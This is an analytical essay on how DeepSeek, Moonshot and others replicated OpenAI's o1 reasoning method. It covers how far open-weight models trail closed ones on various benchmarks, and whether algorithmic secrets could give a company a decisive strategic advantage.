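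The most informative difference is the warm-up, in which a model is trained on examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning. Kimi k1.5 always had one, so Moonshot's result could not show whether a model needs it. R1-Zero showed that a strong enough base model does not. R1 also had a warm-up, so the finished products, R1 and k1.5, are more alike than k1.5 and R1-Zero.

ZOMI, a Chinese lecturer, complains in teaching slides that DeepSeek hides details in its paper, and that Moonshot's paper has plenty of detail on data preparation and general concepts but is hard to put into practice. Outside developers mostly built on R1, whose weights they could download.

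### Three explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Someone leaked the secret | The followers share OpenAI's unpublished choices, and companies with inside contacts arrive early |
| The method was an obvious next step | Several groups were already getting strong results with it before o1, and few went in another direction |
| It was hard to find but easy once shown to work | Nobody had a comparable model before o1, several appeared soon afterwards, and they differed in detail |

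### The case for a leak

A leak could have involved either text written by o1 or knowledge of how OpenAI trained it, and the public accusations concerned text. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reported that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof.

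Even if the charge were true, DeepSeek would not have learned how to train R1-Zero from o1's outputs. The open reproductions also suggest that R1's scores did not depend on copied text.

Some information about the method leaked. In July 2024, two months before o1, Reuters cited a source saying that OpenAI's project, then code-named Strawberry, resembled a published Stanford method called STaR. Interconnects also recalled rumours that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, but added that nobody outside the company understood how that worked.

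Departing staff could have carried more precise knowledge to other companies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped lead its work on training after pretraining, joined Anthropic in August 2024. Yet Anthropic released its first reasoning model after DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Google. This is weak evidence, because release dates are a poor guide to when a company learned something, but it does not fit the simple explanation that inside knowledge decided the order. No public evidence connects a departing OpenAI researcher with the work at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

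The differences between R1 and Kimi k1.5 are also evidence against a leak. Two companies working from the same instructions would probably not have chosen different update rules, treatments of length and ways to start training. DeepSeek would also have had little reason to spend time on tree search and process reward models if it had known that OpenAI used neither.

A much smaller leak is harder to rule out. A competitor told only to "reward the final answer and let the model write for as long as it needs" would have saved months, though it would still have had to decide everything else. OpenAI came close to publishing that instruction itself. In its announcement, it said it had used reinforcement learning and showed that longer reasoning helped, and one of its representatives had publicly called o1 a model and not a system.

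### The case that the method was obvious

Every main component of R1-Zero's training had been published before January 2025. STaR (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write solutions, kept those that reached the right answer and trained the model on them. When the model failed, STaR gave it the answer as a hint and had it write a solution that led there. It then repeated the process with the improved model. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024. In November, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 project named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and released the code. Tülu 3 came after o1, so it is a precursor only of R1 and Kimi k1.5.

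The gains in these papers were far smaller than R1-Zero's.

| Work | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | Grade-school word problems | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeekMath (February 2024) | MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters (November 2024) | Grade-school word problems | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| R1-Zero (January 2025) | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |

The STaR comparison is with the same model trained to answer directly, and the tests differ too much for a precise ranking. But a researcher reading the first two papers in the summer of 2024 would have seen a technique that added about five points. Neither paper showed that much longer training of the same kind, with a stronger model, would produce a new class of system. The Kimi Team wrote in January 2025 that earlier published work on scaling up reinforcement learning "has not produced competitive results". The table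 supports this claim, although the team had an interest in presenting its own work as an advance.

Interconnects, whose author worked on Tülu 3, described R1's cold start and first round of reinforcement learning as scaled-up versions of ideas already discussed extensively. He noted that Tülu 3's models had normally trained for hundreds of steps, and the largest one then in preparation for only about 50, while R1-Zero trained for thousands. The maximum answer length had also increased since DeepSeekMath, whose 1,024-token limit would have cut off most of the reasoning that made R1-Zero successful.

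R1-Zero's training run cost about $202,000 at DeepSeek's prices, which many companies could have paid in early 2024, so cost does not explain why nobody had published such a run. Those companies had no strong reason to expect that accuracy would keep rising after the first few hundred steps, and their base models were weaker than V3-Base, which did not exist until late that year. It is possible that the method became practical only around the time of o1, and that other companies would soon have tried it anyway.

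Outsiders' guesses after September 2024 are the strongest evidence that the method was not obvious. Hong observed in *Commenting on the O1 Implementation* that most online discussion settled on reinforcement learning combined with either tree search or self-play, the two techniques behind DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. Both these people and the research groups that built tree searches knew that o1 worked and had read that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, but they still guessed a more complicated design. Without the announcement, they would have had even less reason to try the simple method.

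The method may have looked obvious inside some companies while outsiders were still arguing about it. OpenAI must have found it attractive enough to fund, and Yang told KrASIA in November 2024 that Moonshot had worked on reinforcement learning "from early on". But he said this two months after o1's release, so it is weak evidence of what Moonshot planned before then.

### What the followers could learn from o1

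Flood Sung, a researcher on k1.5, gave a better account of Moonshot's thinking on the Chinese website Zhihu in January 2025. More than a year earlier, a colleague had trained a small model on arithmetic with every step written out at length and found that it worked very well. Moonshot did not pursue this because long outputs are slow and expensive to generate. It concentrated instead on long inputs, which cost much less to process.

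The release of o1 changed that judgement. Sung wrote that the team then studied OpenAI's public material, including talks by its researchers Noam Brown and Hyung Won Chung. Chung argued that developers should give a model incentives instead of teaching it how to do a task. Sung's team concluded that a fixed procedure such as tree search would restrict the model, which should be free to make mistakes as long as it eventually corrected them and reached the right answer.

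This closely fits the third explanation. Moonshot had seen part of the effect before o1 and had put it aside. The release of o1 gave the company the reason it had lacked to spend money on the idea, and OpenAI's talks helped the team choose between designs. Sung was writing from memory about a successful project, and people tend to tidy such stories. Still, he had little to gain from admitting that his company had overlooked the idea.

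The eight published chains of thought also narrowed down what the method could be, but they didn't settle the question. Qin and colleagues had read the changes of direction in them as the trace of a tree search, while Moonshot read them as a sign that no tree was necessary, and the transcripts were consistent with both.

Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, made the company's most direct comment on whether DeepSeek had found the method on its own. On 28 January 2025 he congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. The comment is good evidence that the two methods overlap, because Chen, unlike outsiders, could compare R1's paper with what OpenAI had done, and he credited DeepSeek in the same week that OpenAI was accusing it of distillation. It is weaker evidence of independence, because Chen could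 not have known everything DeepSeek's researchers had heard. Calling the discovery independent also benefited OpenAI, because it reminded readers that OpenAI had been first.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited published research, saying that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work", according to Entrepreneur. Meta had released the Llama models and so had its own reasons to praise openness, but LeCun's description is compatible with Chen's. DeepSeek could have taken the components from the literature and still had to discover how to make them work at scale.

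Interconnects concluded that new training recipes are not usually "moats", because a proof of concept or a leak spreads the knowledge. The proof of concept explains the replication of reasoning models better than a leak does. The published components made the method possible to find, but their small gains made it easy to ignore until o1 showed that it was worth a serious attempt.

The companies that succeeded quickly, though, already had strong base models and the software for large-scale reinforcement learning. University groups that had seen the same announcement spent the autumn on search or turned to distillation. DeepSeek also had to work through failed experiments, and later groups had trouble matching its scores even with its paper, because the paper left out details.

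### How independent the arrivals were

DeepSeek and Moonshot published on the same day, so neither could have learned the method from the other's paper, though they could have learned from each other's earlier models. Anyone could read the reasoning of DeepSeek's preview model from 20 November and download QwQ from 28 November. Moonshot therefore had up to two months to study far more chains of thought than the eight OpenAI had published. Moonshot's own k0-math came out before either model, which suggests that the company already had its basic approach.

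Alibaba and Google disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether they used the same method or only produced similar-looking text. xAI released its model four weeks after R1, and Anthropic released its model five weeks after. That was probably too little time to build a reasoning model from DeepSeek's paper but enough to change the last stages of training, so their releases can't count as separate discoveries without more information. The nine releases in the timeline therefore shouldn't be counted as nine confirmations that the method was easy to find.

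The documented cases are DeepSeek and Moonshot. Both appear to have worked out for themselves how to reward answers, keep training stable and handle very long chains of thought. But both had seen o1 before they committed to their final designs, so they did not discover independently that such training would pay off. Moonshot's abandoned arithmetic experiment suggests that another company would eventually have found the method without OpenAI's example, but Moonshot had left the experiment unused for about a year when o1 appeared, and nobody can tell how much longer it would have done so.

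## How far the followers were behind

The followers were between five weeks and a year and a half behind, depending on how the gap is counted. People often say about four months, because DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI announced o1.

### Three measures of a lead

The release lag is the time between the leader's release and the follower's. Both dates are public, but the lag does not account for quality, so a company that rushed out a poor imitation would seem to have caught up.

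*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines a follower's score lag as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. The lag depends on the test, and it doesn't show how far ahead the leader is now, because the leader may have released a much better model since T.

The internal lag is the time from the leader's first internal result to the follower's release. It is the closest measure of how long the leader alone had the method, but outsiders rarely know the date of that first result.

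| Measure | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag from o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Release lag from the full o1 | 5 December 2024 | R1 | 46 days |
| Score lag, o1-preview's 44.6% on AIME | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
| Score lag, o1's 74.4% on AIME | 12 September 2024 | R1 | 130 days |
| Score lag, o1-1217's 79.2% on AIME | 17 December 2024 | R1 | 34 days |
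| Score lag, o1-1217's 47.0% on SimpleQA | 17 December 2024 | R1 scored only 30.1% | Over 34 days |
| Internal lag | About June or July 2023 | R1 | About 18 months |

The 34 days are a poor guide to how long DeepSeek needed, because it had had much longer to work towards o1's September score, which was only 5 points lower. The 130 days are a better guide, at least for contest mathematics.

On other tests, R1 had not caught up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, released four months after o1-preview, but says R1 "did not actually catch up".

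OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it on 16 April 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, o3 scores 147.3 and DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scores 142.2, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. By January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, was ahead of o3. That was nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

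The evidence for the internal lag is much weaker. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, press reports based on unnamed sources described an internal project called Q*, which later became Strawberry and then o1. The reports suggest that the early result dated from about June or July of that year. At that stage the system reportedly solved grade-school mathematics problems, far below o1's performance on AIME. Eighteen months is therefore how long OpenAI had the idea, and it probably had a model as good as o1-preview for a much shorter time.

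The comparison also favours the leader, because followers have unreleased results too. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model 165 days after the announcement, so if the rumour is true, nearly all of that time passed after it had reproduced the method. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true gap between the laboratories would probably still be longer than two weeks.

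### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a processor performs. Its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much.

Most of R1's figure is easy to check. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained its base model, with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens:

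6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The reasoning training accounts for the rest. Measured in DeepSeek's processor-hours, it added only about 5%, so the true total may be slightly below 4 × 10²⁴.

Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same calculation for o1. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training took relatively little compute. If either assumption is wrong, the ratio could be quite different. The tenfold difference is therefore mainly a difference between the two base models, and is weak evidence of how efficiently each company taught its model to reason.

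A company that trains later should need less compute for the same result, because pretraining methods and data keep improving and much of that knowledge spreads through papers and open models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 in December. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, for example, those seven months would account for a factor of 3^(7/12), or 1.9. Other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of about five. Possible causes include DeepSeek's own engineering and the answers from OpenAI's models in its pretraining data. R1 should also have needed less compute to train than o1, because it handled only text and knew far fewer facts.

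Followers also save on failed experiments, which these totals leave out. Epoch AI doubts that this saving is large, because MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. It also notes that a follower who learned a method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. That delay was unusually short for reasoning models. Once a base model was ready, the successful R1-Zero and R1 runs took about 12 days of processor time in total.

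Epoch AI's other example of fast replication is RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold used about half the compute (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹) but scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. R1 was likewise a quick, cheaper and slightly weaker copy, although it came much closer to the original in its best subjects.

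### Whether the short lag lasted

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, so R1's four-month lag was fairly ordinary. But the average includes some much longer lags. On the WeirdML benchmark, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It grows by one day every day until a new open-weight model is released, so the average includes the waits between releases, which a score lag measured only on release days leaves out.

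Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months, but the figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates its index each time. An open-weight model has caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, even if its best estimate is lower. Requiring a higher best estimate raises the average lag to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by best estimates Kimi was at least five months behind.

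In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured models' skill at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only got as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

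The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has generally found larger gaps. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI concluded that the company's models lagged behind the best American ones. Two months later, CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American models. In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and level with GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with models about two months old.

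CAISI treats each model as a student sitting an exam. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A program estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

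### Why the estimates differ

Several testers examined GLM-5.2 after its release on 16 June 2026, so it can be used to compare the methods. yaroslavvb found it 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for all subjects and for cyber skills, as well as the developer's own claim about programming.

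| Basis of the comparison | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim, programming | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

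The same model is two to seven months behind, depending on the tests used. That difference is larger than the change in Epoch AI's average gap over three years, so a claim that the gap has narrowed or widened means little unless both figures come from the same tests.

Developers can train towards a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, but not towards a held-out one, which they have never seen. CAISI's results for V4 Pro show how much this difference may matter.

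| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public, cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (private, translating programs between languages) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

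V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics and science tests but trails it by 16 or 17 points on the two held-out tests. *How far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern across other benchmarks and reports that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

Overfitting to public tests can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the public cyber test. Its best results are on exams where every strong model now scores above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. The private tests are both harder and unseen, and nobody has separated the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

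Testing conditions can also exaggerate the gap. To protect private questions, testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on processors it controlled, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's reported GPQA score. Prompts also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt format its developer recommends.

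A follower can concentrate on the skills that the best-known benchmarks measure but lag in others, as most of the early copies of o1 did by focusing on mathematics. This is why two reports on Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, gave very different impressions of it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at building web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models, and beat Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but well short of the best American models' 28.5. Across 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leaders did so in about 20.

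The Axios headline is therefore true of some popular uses but wrong about cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the cyber results support the allegations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. That is possible, but a company that had simply trained less on cyber tasks would get the same results.

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, so a user could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the same money. Extra attempts help when a program can recognise a success, so the lag may be shorter at equal spending than at equal tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study in which raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of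 task that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. The same study put open models 5.7 months behind.

The price advantage is not always so large. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Testers can date a closed model only from when they learn of it. OpenAI published scores for the full o1 84 days before releasing it, and for o3 117 days before. If delays of that length are typical, an estimate based on release dates understates the leader's advantage by three or four months. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own figure may be too low. Some of the most capable models are never released, so they have no release date to count from.

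### The newest figures

Later estimates from 2026 mostly fall in the same range.

| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models against American ones | 4 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
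| December | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the furniture result from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which draws on about fifteen benchmarks. The newest numbers come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

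A lag measured from scores is slow to reflect a sudden improvement in the leading models, because the follower's distance from older models stays the same. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimated that Anthropic's April 2026 Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. AISI therefore warned that its 4-to-7-month estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat that jump.

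Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the gap could grow to nine months because the United States has restricted Chinese companies' access to rented processors abroad and American developers have made distillation harder. The measured evidence for this projection is a large difference on the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, but Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

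People close to the industry disagree about whether the gap is widening. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that it may be. In August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) described it as odd that American companies had such a lead in resources yet "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". The measurements so far support Interconnects. Nearly two years after R1, the best open-weight models were still roughly three to seven months behind on most tests, even though American companies had much more compute throughout.

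## Whether fast replication rules out a decisive advantage from algorithmic secrets

R1 came out about four months after o1, and one could conclude from this that no AI company will ever get permanently ahead by keeping its methods secret. The extreme form of such a lead is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder "achieve complete world domination". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that the holder might never use this ability.

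R1 is the basis for an argument that algorithmic secrets cannot give anyone a lasting lead, let alone a decisive one. Training models to reason was among the largest recent improvements in algorithms, and rivals could do it within months. The argument is that lesser discoveries should be no harder to copy.

### How large the gain from reasoning was

Researchers measure an improvement in algorithms by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra training compute needed to raise scores by the same amount. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated this for o1 by fitting an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach o1's score. Dividing that by GPT-4o's compute gave a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Other tests and a pair of Claude models gave results between 1 and 100, with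 a central estimate of around 10.

The estimate is rough. OpenAI has not said that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the calculation for Claude assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The later GPT models also had better pretraining methods, and the curve includes the resulting gains in the effect of extra compute. It therefore overstates that effect, and the true gain from reasoning may be larger than estimated.

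Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Epoch AI attributes the gain from reasoning about equally to the training and to the longer thinking. The two effects multiply, so a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

The gain also depends on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on mock AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and tests of creative writing and of guessing a photograph's location showed little.

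Epoch AI suggests that the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger than that from the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that suggest otherwise. It estimates that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was about 77-fold for the largest training runs of 2017, though this figure is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. It is safer to call reasoning one of the largest recent gains than the largest ever.

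### How much time a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose a rival never learns the method and has to match o1 by using more compute. If frontier training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a gain of G is worth

months = 12 × ln G / ln g

With fivefold annual growth in compute, a tenfold gain equals 12 × ln 10 / ln 5, or about 17 months of growth. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models, which would make it 20 months. The rival would also benefit from ordinary improvements that spread through the field. If those cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the rival's effective compute would grow 15-fold a year.

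| Size of the gain | Head start, compute growth only | Head start, with shared progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 20 months |

DeepSeek matched o1-preview's AIME score in a little over two months and o1's in a little over four. At the central estimate, copying the method removed more than half of OpenAI's head start, even on the less favourable assumption. If the gain was 3 and progress was shared, the head start would have been five months, which is close to the time DeepSeek took, and the episode would be weak evidence of how fast secrets spread. The argument from R1 therefore holds only if the gain was large, as it probably was in contest mathematics.

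### Aschenbrenner on secrets and chips

In June 2024, three months before o1, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for the value of algorithmic secrets in *lock down the labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. He thought American companies were years ahead, so if they could keep their methods secret, the advantage "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised China's costs perhaps threefold.

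Aschenbrenner argued that secrets had mattered so little until then because researchers had published nearly everything, including the basic idea of training Transformers on internet text, so companies differed mainly in how much money they had. By 2024, he wrote, most progress came from a few companies that had stopped publishing, and he expected them to pull away from the rest. He mentioned reinforcement learning as a candidate for the next major advance.

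He also argued that companies can keep secrets if they try. Staff of quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation could give away their firm's whole advantage, yet the firms keep that advantage. He also cited Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 reluctantly withheld his finding that graphite absorbs few neutrons. German physicists then measured graphite wrongly, had no other result to check theirs against, and built their reactor programme around heavy water.

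The replication of o1 supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Reinforcement learning was the next advance, and it was worth roughly as much as he had said such a secret would be. Several research groups also lost months on tree search because OpenAI did not say what it had done, much as the Germans lost time over graphite. But the security measures he proposed, such as vetting staff and restricting who knows what, would not have helped much here, because OpenAI itself announced that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked. It had a product to sell, whereas a trading firm can profit from its methods without showing customers what they achieve.

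### Amodei on the cheap early stage

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written a week after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the model was no great surprise. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds ways to use its compute more efficiently, most of them giving a gain of about 1.2 times, some about 2 times and a very few about 10 times. He guessed that together these lower the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year.

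On that trend, he expected a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. He judged DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, to be worse than those models by about a factor of 2 in compute, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, "for a good deal less cost".

Amodei considered R1 less interesting than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could afford to catch up. He called this a temporary "crossover point". He expected few companies to keep up once spending on reinforcement learning reached hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

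DeepSeek's figures support Amodei's view of the cost, since the successful R1-Zero run took about $202,000 of processor time. His forecast has held up less well, since open-weight models have stayed within months of the leading models. He had an interest in the question, because he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls. But his account of January 2025 doesn't depend on that forecast. If R1 was developed quickly because the first gains were cheap, it is poor evidence about methods whose first gains are expensive.

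### Epoch AI on copying and compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not keep up by using it more efficiently. One reason is that the leaders also copy smaller companies, by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring researchers from such companies. Once everyone has adopted a technique, it no longer helps to offset the tenfold gap in compute. The leaders can also run more experiments, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

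Epoch AI also looked at economists' work on how research spreads between companies. By one estimate, when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. This benefit is hard to convert into compute, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but it does not look large enough to replace nine-tenths of a company's processors. Distillation helps followers more, but Epoch AI doubts that it closes the whole gap. Epoch AI allows that reasoning may be an exception, a single discovery big enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute, and notes that a company with plenty of compute made that discovery.

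*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best statistical support for this view. It compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving. Its regression divides each score into the effects of training compute, progress shared by the whole field, lasting advantages of particular developers, and everything else. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end.

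Some developers do get more from their compute than others. Microsoft got about 60 times as much as small developers did, though its models in the sample were mostly small, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The coefficients imply a factor of about 10 for OpenAI, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no advantage. Compute efficiency can also vary by a factor of about 40 among one developer's models, which is hard to reconcile with a company applying the same set of secrets to every model.

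Using this study to dismiss algorithmic secrets has two problems. First, Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute used to write answers. With those models added, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Second, the study explains growth over a period when the best model's training compute rose about 5,000-fold, by outside estimates. A tenfold advantage is small compared with that, but it could still decide a contest between two companies that have similar amounts of compute at the same time.

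If Epoch AI is right, the speed of replication matters less than people who argue from R1 assume. A leader could lose every secret within months and stay ahead because it has more chips. Fast copying would then rule out a decisive advantage from algorithmic secrets, but not one from compute, which is the bigger source.

### What made o1 easy to follow

OpenAI sold o1 to the public and announced that its method worked. Other researchers had already published the main components, and the first large gains were inexpensive to achieve. An algorithmic secret could last longer where these conditions don't hold.

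**Methods that stay inside a company.** Press reports date OpenAI's early results to about June or July 2023. No rival released a comparable model for about the next 14 months, but DeepSeek did so within four months of OpenAI announcing o1. This comparison exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's silence, because its early system was far weaker than o1. But Moonshot returned to its own shelved experiment with long reasoning only after the announcement. If a company found a better way to train models and used it only for its own research, rivals would have no such announcement to spur them.

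The evidence is also biased towards secrets that got out. Outsiders can measure how quickly a method was copied only if they learn that it exists, so a secret that a company has kept for three years will not appear in their list of cases.

A company that keeps a method secret by selling nothing made with it has to rely on investors' money. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, thought a leading project could do this for about five years, and noted that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. A company can also sell a model while hiding how it trained it, as OpenAI did, but then rivals at least know what is possible.

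**Many small secrets.** A reasoning model looks different from an ordinary one, so everyone could see that OpenAI had changed something, but using a finished model doesn't reveal a 20% gain in training efficiency. Thirteen such gains would multiply to a factor of 10.7, as much as reasoning was worth, and a rival would have to find each one separately.

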